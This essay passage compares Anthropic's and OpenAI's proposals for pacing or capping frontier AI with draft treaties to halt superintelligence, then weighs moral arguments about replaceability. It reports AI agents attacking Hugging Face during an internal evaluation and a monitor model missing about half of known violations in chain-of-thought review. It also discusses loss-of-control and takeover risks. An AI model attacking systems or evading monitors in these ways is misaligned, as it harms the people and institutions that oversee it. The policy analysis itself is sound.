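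2. A government agency, or an outside body that it licenses, tests and audits the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, the authorities can block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
3. Companies admit embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's.
4. A company waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
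5. The authorities can stop a company from training or deploying a model that reaches a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

The first and second principles would change current practice the most, because they apply to what companies do internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal evaluation, so a rule about releases alone would not have covered them.

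The waiting period is the newest idea. A company can now put a model to work on its successor as soon as training ends. Under the fourth principle, the new model would have to wait while people studied it, and older models would keep helping with development. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period on itself, with an exemption for safety and security work.

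A wait of this length would slow recursive self-improvement without stopping it, and how much it did so would depend heavily on how the rule was worded. A company could divide one large improvement into several small ones, each too minor to count as "much more capable". It could also label its research as safety work, since a lot of research helps with both safety and capability. An embedded evaluator might notice either trick, so the fourth principle depends on the third.

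Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed the law. He therefore goes further than David Sacks, who relied on liability alone. On China, Amodei supports three export-control bills, which thezvi lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

### OpenAI's moving limit

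NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a short statement of their own on the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* contains two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though these limits can rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

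Altman and Brockman support the first principle because they think even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Amodei, by contrast, believes that careful developers can make the risks "very small". He mainly wants to regulate how fast capabilities grow, while Altman and Brockman want to cap them, at least until people have earned the right to raise the cap.

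A ceiling needs a measure, and OpenAI proposes perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen in training and, at each point, gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gives the actual tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

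A perfect predictor would give every actual token a probability of 1 and score 0. Perplexity is e raised to the score, if the logarithms are natural. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published eight days earlier, Pachocki disclosed its models' scores on the company's internal code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Models scoring below 0.8 brought major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7, a perplexity of about 2, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

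Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can monitor AI much better. His example of such an improvement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. This seems the right place to start, because GPT-6.2 Astra missed about half of the known violations when it could read another model's reasoning.

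He admits four faults in the measure:

- Companies test on different text and train on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable.
- Predicting the next token isn't a task that anybody cares about for its own sake.
- Perplexity leaves out improvements made after the initial training, or pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable and doesn't lower its perplexity.
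- Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and nobody knows where the floor is. Close to the floor, a small fall in the score could mean a large gain in intelligence.

The third fault looks the most serious. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same perplexity score despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed all of that progress. But thezvi also quotes a METR researcher who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Microsoft's AI chief also doubts that scores from different laboratories can be compared, and that Pachocki gave no figure or date for the first limit.

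### Who decides, who checks and what happens to violators

Under Amodei's principles, Congress would write the rules and an agency would decide whether a particular model may go ahead. In its statement, OpenAI asks developers to work together on common standards and says that society must eventually decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but it doesn't name anyone who would decide on society's behalf. In an earlier post on governing superintelligence, OpenAI wrote that people around the world should democratically set the bounds for AI, but that it didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this, and it still hasn't proposed one.

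Amodei would have testers and embedded evaluators do the checking. Their work could turn into a formality, and Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's AI law and kept another as its real policy. Still, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relayed it from Reuters, Pachocki's proposal doesn't even say who would verify that a developer had met the milestone, or how to measure it.

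Under Amodei's plan, a company that broke the rules could have its model blocked and face lawsuits. OpenAI's statement contains no penalties. A company that ignored a shared limit would presumably suffer some embarrassment, and its rivals would then have a reason to ignore the limit too.

The US government can already hold models back. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' findings about it, according to Fortune. Amodei's proposed law would give officials a regular procedure for such decisions and extend their power to training. OpenAI's limits would bind companies only if a government adopted them or the companies found a way to punish each other, and punishing each other would bring back the antitrust problem.

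### Doubts about the leaders

David Karpf, a political scientist who writes about the technology industry, objects that companies should not set their own pace. The objection is fair, since companies profit from speed and voters can't remove their executives. Amodei largely agrees, writing in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that he wants enforceable standards for the whole frontier industry. He defends voluntary steps by arguing that companies already set the pace, so they may as well set a slower one until a law arrives. Karpf's objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's statement, which includes no role for a regulator.

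Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries about the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Any agency with power over a valuable industry can abuse that power or fall under the influence of the companies it regulates. Courts, published reasons and independent evaluators would reduce this danger but not remove it. Amodei asks for a clear procedure before officials block a model, but a White House that favoured some companies over others could still use that power to do real harm.

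Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that a company that tries to lead makes everyone go faster. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top". The company builds frontier models and shows that careful practices are possible, which puts pressure on others to copy them. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that a company can exert the same pressure without leading, though less strongly. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could then do much of the good from second place.

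Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and that its record justifies the strategy overall. The story about recruits suggests that careful practices spread, but it comes from the company with the most to gain from believing it, and it can't show whether the good outweighs the harm from the added speed.

The objection also exposes a weakness in treating the lead as a budget. A leader can gain six months by holding its rivals back or by moving faster itself. If it moves faster, dangerous capabilities also arrive earlier, and the time it later spends on safety may only replace the time it used up getting ahead. This is a good argument for relying on export controls rather than speed, and for being suspicious of anyone who wants to accelerate now so that they can slow down later.

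Others suspect that the plan protects the leading companies. When Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have the option of a temporary pause, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called this "pretty convenient" for a company whose billions in revenue would keep coming in while its competitors stood still. Some readers took the September essay as marketing before Anthropic's stock market debut, which followed on 19 November and raised $81 billion. Le Pogam argued that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and then shut out newcomers.

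Amodei has long said that regulation should put lighter burdens on small companies away from the frontier, as Lawfare noted. This answers only part of the complaint, because a small company that succeeds will eventually reach the frontier and face the full burden. Better evidence in his favour is that he opposes letting federal law override stricter state laws or shield companies that comply from lawsuits, since a company seeking protection would be expected to ask for both. The waiting period might even help challengers, because a company that is catching up would not have to wait if the rule applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own trial does.

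Mowshowitz supports most of the five principles but thinks they fall well short of what the danger requires. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that he believes it can be built safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states. Delaying the benefits would be a real loss, but one worth accepting if the alternative were a serious chance of extinction. The remaining reason is Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz could find no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes this, or of how he would discover that he was wrong in time to stop.

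## The case for a binding international halt or cap

Mowshowitz asked whether Amodei would accept an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Several groups have drafted agreements of roughly that kind because they think it isn't enough for the leading country to slow down only as far as its lead allows. That approach is meant to let a country be careful and still come first, but coming first is worth nothing if nobody can control what the leader eventually builds.

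The argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay from June 2026, contrasts it with nuclear weapons. A bomb is a tool under its owner's control, but a superintelligent system would be an agent with its own objectives, so the country that built it might have no more control over it than its enemies did. Lord Hunt, a British peer, similarly argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that governments racing for a military advantage could lose control of their own military systems, which is in no country's interest.

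If this is right, the first premise of the competition argument is false, because the winner gets no power. An American government would still have good reason to fear a Chinese superintelligence, but it would have just as much reason to fear an American one.

The argument is most persuasive to people who are fairly sure that control would fail. Someone who puts the chance of that at 10 percent still has to care who wins in the other 90 percent of cases. For such readers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that a 10 percent chance of extinction is already unacceptable. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, points out that governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry for risks hundreds of times less likely. Under this different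 argument, a government should give up a prize it would probably get in order to avoid a smaller chance of losing everything.

Scher and colleagues also think pacing would provide too little time. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, while they think a halt may have to last decades. Many people in the industry expect AI to do much of the alignment research, in which case a short slowdown might be enough. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that stronger ones may already be misaligned.

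Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, goes further in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, claiming that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That seems too strong, since even the MIRI team says that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute takes a milder line. His *Statement* (2026) welcomed the call for pacing that world leaders made at the United Nations in September, but asked for practical solutions.

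### Why a halt needs more members than pacing

A halt that lasts decades has to cover practically everyone, because any developer who keeps working will eventually catch up with those who stopped. A country that only slows down can ignore developers who are too far behind to catch up during the slowdown. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without restricting anyone else, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

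The MIRI team also cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls by two-thirds each year as algorithms improve. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. If the trend held, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in three days after five years of progress, and in about 18 minutes after ten. Enforcing the treaty would then require policing home computers, which the team considers undesirable and perhaps impossible. The team therefore wants to restrict research as well as large training runs.

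Not every government would have to sign the agreement. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. A coalition that controlled these suppliers could refuse chips to everyone outside it. Taiwan's disputed status would make membership awkward, so one proposal is for Taiwan to declare itself bound by the agreement, as it already does with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

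A signatory might also cheat. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, notes that the advantage from cheating could be tremendous if the resulting system were at least roughly aligned. So a treaty isn't stable just because a winner would gain nothing from uncontrollable AI. Governments have to believe this, and one government confident that it could control the system is enough to threaten the treaty. Manheim proposes that states publicly agree to punish a defector by more than it gained, but a country that really did control a superintelligence would be very hard to punish. For that case, the agreement would also include instructions for the future AI on how to put the defection right, but this relies on a system whose good behaviour is in doubt.

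### The MIRI draft

The draft's main rule sorts training runs by size:

- Up to 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must open its code and data to inspection and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

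A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. The main cap is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The team would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

An Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, runs the agreement by consensus. A technical body does the daily work, and either country can veto its decisions. The head of that body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

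Each country has 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and put it in a declared facility. It must register the location, type and number of the chips, update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Owners keep their chips and can run existing models on them while inspectors check how they are used. Whether such checks would work is a separate question. The 16-H100 threshold fits the training cap because an undeclared cluster of that size would need two years to complete a training run that exceeds the cap.

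The research rules are the most unusual part. They would restrict research on better methods of training general-purpose AI, on spreading training across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. If the technical body prohibits a line of research, nobody would be allowed to fund, publish or teach it. Officials from both countries would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. The team thinks this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

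The draft is from November 2025, and by its own reasoning it is now dated. At a threefold gain per year, 10^24 FLOP now achieves about as much as 3 × 10^24 did then, which is roughly the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. A bigger problem is that the draft lets people keep running existing models. That looked reasonably safe because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI in the AISI directors' letter suggest that this has changed. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI can do much of AI research, an agreement must also control what people do with finished models, which takes more invasive monitoring. A halt signed today would need either that monitoring or a requirement to switch off the newest models.

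### The Statement and its two conditions

Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The signatories include people as far apart as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organisers' own polling found 64 percent agreement and 5 percent support for the status quo. People might answer differently if a pollster told them the downsides of a ban.

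Scientific consensus is about whether the technology is safe, while public buy-in is about consent, so people could refuse even a safe system because, for example, it would put most of them out of work. The Statement says the prohibition should not end before both conditions hold, but it doesn't say that the prohibition must end once they do.

The statement leaves open who would judge whether a consensus exists and how broad it must be. This vagueness probably made it easier for Bannon and Rice to sign the same text, but a treaty would have to settle such questions. It would also have to define where the development of superintelligence begins, because a company can always claim that its next model will fall short of it. The MIRI draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development over its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says.

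### A pause that depends on a finding

Other designs keep development legal until something goes wrong. An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), proposed two thresholds for computing power. No state would let developers pass the Moratorium Threshold, and crossing the Danger Threshold would bring regulation.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed that draft and its successors and found that the compute threshold for international rules ranged from 10^21 FLOP in Miotti and Wasil's treaty to 10^25 in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI. This ten-thousandfold range shows how little anyone knows about how much compute makes a model dangerous. Some drafts would let only a joint international laboratory build the largest models.

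Their own proposal is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Barten's organisation, the Existential Risk Observatory, first suggested in 2024. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* calls for states to agree in advance on what they would do "once we get too close to loss of control". Most of the treaty would apply from the start, and only the pause is conditional.

Under the 2025 version, public AI safety institutes such as the UK's AISI set a compute threshold and revise it over time. They test every model above the threshold at intervals during development, with some access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies report how much compute their customers use. If an institute finds that a model poses an unacceptable risk, member states must ensure that its development stops. The treaty would ideally cover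 military and government models too, and it would need the United States and China as members. Unlike some rival drafts, it makes no exception for an international laboratory.

A government that thinks the warnings are exaggerated could sign this treaty and expect never to pause anything, so the treaty is much easier to accept than an immediate halt. But the finding could come too late. Scholefield and colleagues admit that the science of testing is immature, and they quote AISI's statement that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They partly make up for this by putting the burden on developers, since the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable.

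The treaty's effect would depend heavily on how convinced the institutes must be that a model is safe. An institute that shared the AISI directors' doubts about current safety techniques and read the treaty strictly could stop the next big model immediately. A lenient institute might wait for proof of danger, in which case the treaty would do little more than require inspections.

Supporters of an immediate ban don't want to depend on that judgement. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot". The MIRI team argues that the halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards states must also control everyone who can run it.

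| | Scher and colleagues | Future of Life Institute | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The halt starts when the agreement enters into force | None; the signatories want a prohibition without waiting for a danger signal | Oversight starts at a compute threshold; a pause follows a finding of unacceptable risk |
| Scope | Training, chips, chip production and AI research, with the aim of covering every country | The development of superintelligence | Models above the threshold, whether civilian or military, in member states |
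| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | At least until both conditions hold | No term for the treaty or for a pause |
| Enforcement | Inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | None specified | Audits and inspections; each state stops its own developers |
| Exit | The Executive Council can amend the limits by consensus; a state can leave on 12 months' notice if it gives up its large chip clusters | Scientific consensus and public buy-in are both required | None specified |

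The newest drafts are national bills. On 8 September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced one that would ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to press for an international ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced similar legislation in the United States, and ControlAI has shown its own draft to congressional offices of both parties. Miotti is also encouraged that JD Vance has told AI companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". A national ban would not bind foreign developers, so Miotti wants the United States to begin with bilateral agreements and work with its allies to deter everyone else.

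### Too much power for the state

The MIRI draft would give governments power over who may do certain kinds of research, and it would give Washington and Beijing most of the control over where the limits are set. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that even much milder restrictions would concentrate power. A Chinese computer scientist whose government already watches him closely would have particular reason to object to a treaty that also subjects him to interviews by foreigners. In the United States, the ban on publishing some research could conflict with the First Amendment. American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even in private, but the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled whether this is constitutional.

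Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They want safeguards such as narrowly defined powers, transparency and multilateral control. They also note that the American government already restricts nuclear research and inspects nuclear sites.

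This reply is consistent with the claim that nobody could control superintelligence, because it addresses what happens if that claim is wrong. Everyone loses if control fails, and a handful of people may rule everyone else if it succeeds. That is a fairly good argument for some kind of halt, but it doesn't show that these particular governments could safely hold these particular powers. The draft covers the powers in much more detail than the safeguards.

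The conditional treaty requires far less. It has no list of forbidden research and doesn't track individual researchers. It also doesn't restrict improvements to algorithms, so developers could do more and more below any fixed threshold, and the institutes would have to keep lowering it.

### Force against countries that never agreed

Article XII of the MIRI draft allows members to take "Protective Actions" against any state or group trying to build superintelligence, including one that never joined. These actions range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A member taking such action must publish its reasons, name its targets and say when it will stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

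One objection to such a treaty is that enforcing it could start a war. Proponents reply that states already use force to stop programs they consider dangerous, as the United States and Israel did when they struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, and that written rules both deter violators and make abuse less likely. Without a threat of force, a reckless outsider could build the AI that members had agreed not to build.

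The rules have a serious gap, however. A state can attack on what it considers credible evidence, and the Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards. Since the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The draft also relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense of the term.

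Military force is least useful against the countries that matter most, because they have nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in a small state would be dangerous but possible, while bombing one in a nuclear-armed state could itself cause a catastrophe. If the United States or China left the agreement, the other would have to decide whether to risk that. The team admits that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions. It mentions two possible remedies, kill switches that would let each country disable the other's chips and moving important data centres to third countries, but leaves both out of the draft.

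Scholefield and colleagues prefer inducements, and think the most promising are trade and a share in the benefits of AI. For instance, certified countries could trade AI products only with one another. This would pressure a country that wants customers, but it would do little to sway a government convinced that superintelligence would make it invincible.

### A halt that never ends

A temporary halt could easily become permanent. Scientists may never agree that superintelligence is safe, and officials would take the blame for a disaster if they lifted the halt, while few people would blame them for the benefits lost by keeping it. The MIRI draft makes this more likely. Its articles contain no clause that ends the halt, so only the Executive Council can permanently loosen the limits, and either founding member can block that. A country that was behind when the halt began might willingly block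 it for a long time.

The team lists possible conditions for lifting the restrictions in its commentary, not in the articles. They include an alignment research field with several years of success, agreement that its methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Leaders might add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. The team argues for an agreement that permits a long halt, because it can end early if the alignment problem proves easy, whereas a short one may expire before anyone has solved it. In the meantime, people would keep today's AI and continue developing specialised systems.

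The first part of that reply assumes that Washington and Beijing would agree when the time came. A drafter could improve the odds by having the halt expire every few years unless both renewed it, but then either could end it alone. Probably no rule protects fully against both dangers, and people who think extinction is a serious possibility will prefer the risk of stopping for too long.

A halt could also obstruct the research needed to end it, because some of the failures that worry people most may appear only in systems more capable than any that exist, which the halt would forbid anyone to build. Under the draft, alignment researchers could still study existing models, which Amodei pointed out are much better to study than those they had in 2023. The technical body could also make exceptions for safety work, though the United States or China could veto them.

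## What a good reply to a risk warning has to show

A critic can find holes in every draft treaty, and just as many in the plan to win a race. To compare the two replies fairly, people need to put the same questions to both. Seven seem to matter most:

- Relevance: does the reply deal with the risk in the warning, or with a different one?
- Effect on the risk: how much smaller or larger would the risk be than if nobody adopted the plan?
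- Feasibility: could the people who would have to carry out the plan actually do it?
- Cheating: what happens if someone breaks the rules, and how soon would the others find out?
- Cost of delay: what do people lose while they wait?
- Reversibility: if the plan turns out to be a mistake, can anyone undo it?
- Legitimacy: who decides, and who bears the cost?

People usually ask these questions only about proposals for coordination. Anyone who proposes a treaty soon has to explain how inspectors would detect cheating, but officials who promise to win the AI race rarely have to explain how they would control the AI they build.

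### A plan to win is also a plan

A reply about who is ahead in AI development doesn't answer a warning about loss of control. A coordination proposal can also fail to address the risk it is meant to answer. For example, a cap on new training runs doesn't stop criminals from using a model that anyone can already download.

To judge a plan's effect on the risk, people need a realistic idea of what would happen without it. Supporters of a treaty sometimes compare it with a race that has no rules, although governments would probably pass some safety laws anyway. Supporters of racing tend to treat the rival's speed as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) objects that a country can influence whether its rival races.

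Their paper also shows that a racing country would have to avoid a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls the AI, and a preventive war by a rival that expects to lose. It would have to avoid both a series of smaller shocks that ends in collapse and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users want. These dangers have different causes, so a country could prevent one and still suffer another. For example, a secure, well-run American project might keep its technology from China but frighten China into attacking. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes a similar point about companies, which may cut safety so much in a race that winning is barely worth it.

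The best safety argument for moving fast is that alignment researchers need more powerful models to work with, which is also an argument made against a halt. It at least addresses the risk that the warning describes. But it supports building models at a pace that safety researchers can keep up with, which isn't obviously the fastest possible pace.

People who argue for racing need to explain how they would deal with cheating, just as supporters of a treaty do, because a spy could copy the leader's model as easily as a treaty member could train one in secret. They may also be relying on promises from their own side. If the plan is to get ahead and then slow down for safety, someone has to make the winning company slow down when it has the most to gain from continuing.

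A pause delays medicines that AI might have helped to find, while a race delays the work of developing inspections and building trust between governments. That work probably gets harder as the stakes rise.

Governments can lift a pause, at least in principle, whereas nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But the effects of a pause can also be irreversible, because a country that stops alone may never catch up if whoever takes the lead uses their power to prevent it.

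Neither plan does very well on legitimacy. A race exposes everyone on Earth to a risk that a few executives and officials chose, and most people live outside the United States and China. A treaty run from Washington and Beijing would also leave those people out of the decision, and it would make them wait for the benefits of AI.

### From "it will happen anyway" to "we may do it"

Much of the moral appeal of the competition argument comes from the inference that we do nothing wrong by building the system, because it will exist whatever we do. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation in Glover, 2003). He described a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody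 else will do it if he refuses. Glover pointed out that this would excuse almost anything, since there is always someone willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer.

Glover defended consequentialism, the view that people should judge acts by their results, so he couldn't reply that weapons research is wrong whatever happens. He looked instead for results the scientist had left out. If he turned the job down, the scientist could spend his time on something useful. Refusing on principle would also make the work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and deliberately did it badly, the habit of deceit might spread to the rest of his life. Glover also described spirals, in which each person's choice affects what others choose. When people sell a currency, for instance, confidence in it falls and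 more people sell.

Glover admitted that an obscure scientist with a family to feed and no other offers might still do better by taking the job. But this exception depends on hardly anyone noticing his choice, and Glover contrasted him with someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. A frontier AI company is much more like Russell, because rivals, investors and governments would notice if it stopped, though they might not follow its example.

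Other people think the inference fails even if the results are the same either way. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, used to put more weight on replaceability, the idea that a worker's real effect is only the difference between her and whoever would otherwise have taken the job. It corrected itself in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), noting that most non-consequentialists think it wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do so. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large AI models, argues on grounds of integrity that it matters whether we are the ones who build a bad model, and that people have reasons not to build what they can't endorse.

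Glover distrusted this kind of answer. Someone who refuses to do wrong himself may leave other people worse off, and the answer relies on a disputed moral difference between doing harm and allowing it.

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), the philosopher William MacAskill gives a stronger defence of the inference. He imagines an engineer who works for a petrochemical company to give away much of her salary. If her replacement would have caused the same emissions, the people she supposedly harms are no worse off because she took the job, and her donations may leave them better off. A safety-minded AI company can similarly argue that the public is better off with it at the frontier than with whoever would take its place.

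MacAskill doesn't defend "reprehensible" careers, such as working as a hitman or a concentration camp guard. He is also writing about a single employee in a competitive job market, who is easier to replace than a company with thousands of specialists and billions of dollars' worth of chips. Whether building frontier AI is more like petrochemical engineering or contract killing depends partly on how likely a disaster is, so the comparison can't settle the argument between people who disagree about the danger.

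### When rivals fill part of the gap

The reply "someone else will build it" doesn't establish when they will build it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a leading developer is bringing a dangerous kind of AI forward by twelve months. If it abstained, its rivals would hire some of its staff, buy its chips and win its customers, making up for part of its absence. If they made up for half, that AI would arrive six months later than if the developer had continued.

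The developer may also do some good by staying, perhaps by publishing safety research that its rivals use. Suppose this is worth as much as three months of delay. Then the better choice, judged by results alone, depends on how much of the gap the rivals fill:

| Share of the gap that rivals fill | Delay if the developer abstains | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 12 months | Abstain |
| 50 percent | 6 months | Abstain |
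| 75 percent | 3 months | Equally good |
| 90 percent | About 5 weeks | Stay |
| 100 percent | None | Stay |

Abstaining is the better choice if rivals would fill less than 75 percent of the gap the developer leaves, and staying is better if they would fill more. But this threshold depends on the value of the developer's good influence, which the developer has strong reason to exaggerate. If it would do no good by staying, abstaining is better at every level below 100 percent. At 100 percent, the choice makes no difference to the risk, and the remaining reason to stay is presumably money. However, if a careless rival would take over the developer's customers, leaving could do harm even when it gains some time.

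The developer won't know how much of the gap its rivals would fill. If it thinks they are equally likely to fill half or all of it, the expected delay is three months, and the developer would be wrong to treat the delay as zero just because zero is possible. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that 50% of a large harm is still a large harm.

A developer might reply that five weeks is too short to matter. In Glover's story, a hundred bandits steal lunch from a hundred villagers, each bandit taking one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice one missing bean, but together the bandits take everything. Glover held each bandit responsible for his fraction of the harm. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, calls this the principle of divisibility.

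Developers that would each cause only a short delay by stopping alone could cause a much longer one by stopping together. Suppose each of four developers correctly says that if it stopped, the other three would fill 90 percent of the gap, leaving a delay of five weeks. If all four stopped, the delay would last until somebody else caught up. That could take years, while adding up the four separate delays gives less than five months. Each developer's excuse is true only because the other three keep working, so it gives no reason why all four shouldn't stop together.

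### "I cannot stop it" and "we cannot stop it"

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a simpler version of the problem. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that his shot made no difference. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In his view, the group that does the harm is the smallest group whose members could have prevented it if they had all acted differently. For frontier AI, that would probably mean the few leading developers rather than the many companies far behind them.

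Parfit later withdrew part of this view. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he argued that each person may act rightly given what the others do, even though they act wrongly together. He now thought that what matters in practice is the expected effect of each person's own choice. The dispute about his original view continued in several later papers, including *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004).

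For a developer, Parfit's earlier and later views are closer in practice than they look. In 1984 Parfit wrote that someone who has done the best he can alone should still ask whether he could persuade a group to do better. On his later view, even a slight chance that enough others will join is a reason to hold back, provided that holding back can't make things worse. The later view also counts a person's influence on others. If X and Y agree beforehand that both will shoot, each acts wrongly because his agreement makes the other likely to shoot. Two governments are in a similar position if each promises to race because the other will.

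Developers may be able to stop AI development together even if none of them can stop it alone. The word "we" can obscure this difference, as when Bessent said "we can't pause on AI" and meant only the United States. To show that the United States and China couldn't stop together, he would need evidence about what China would do if the United States offered to stop too.

A developer can give evidence that it would stop if the others did by making a conditional promise. Parfit describes an agreement in which each person promises to hold back on condition that everyone else makes the same promise. Nobody gives anything up until everyone has joined. A developer that says it would gladly stop if the others did, but refuses to make such a promise, may not want to stop, or may expect the others to break their word. In the second case, it could say what kind of inspection would reassure it.

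### Wishing for an agreement

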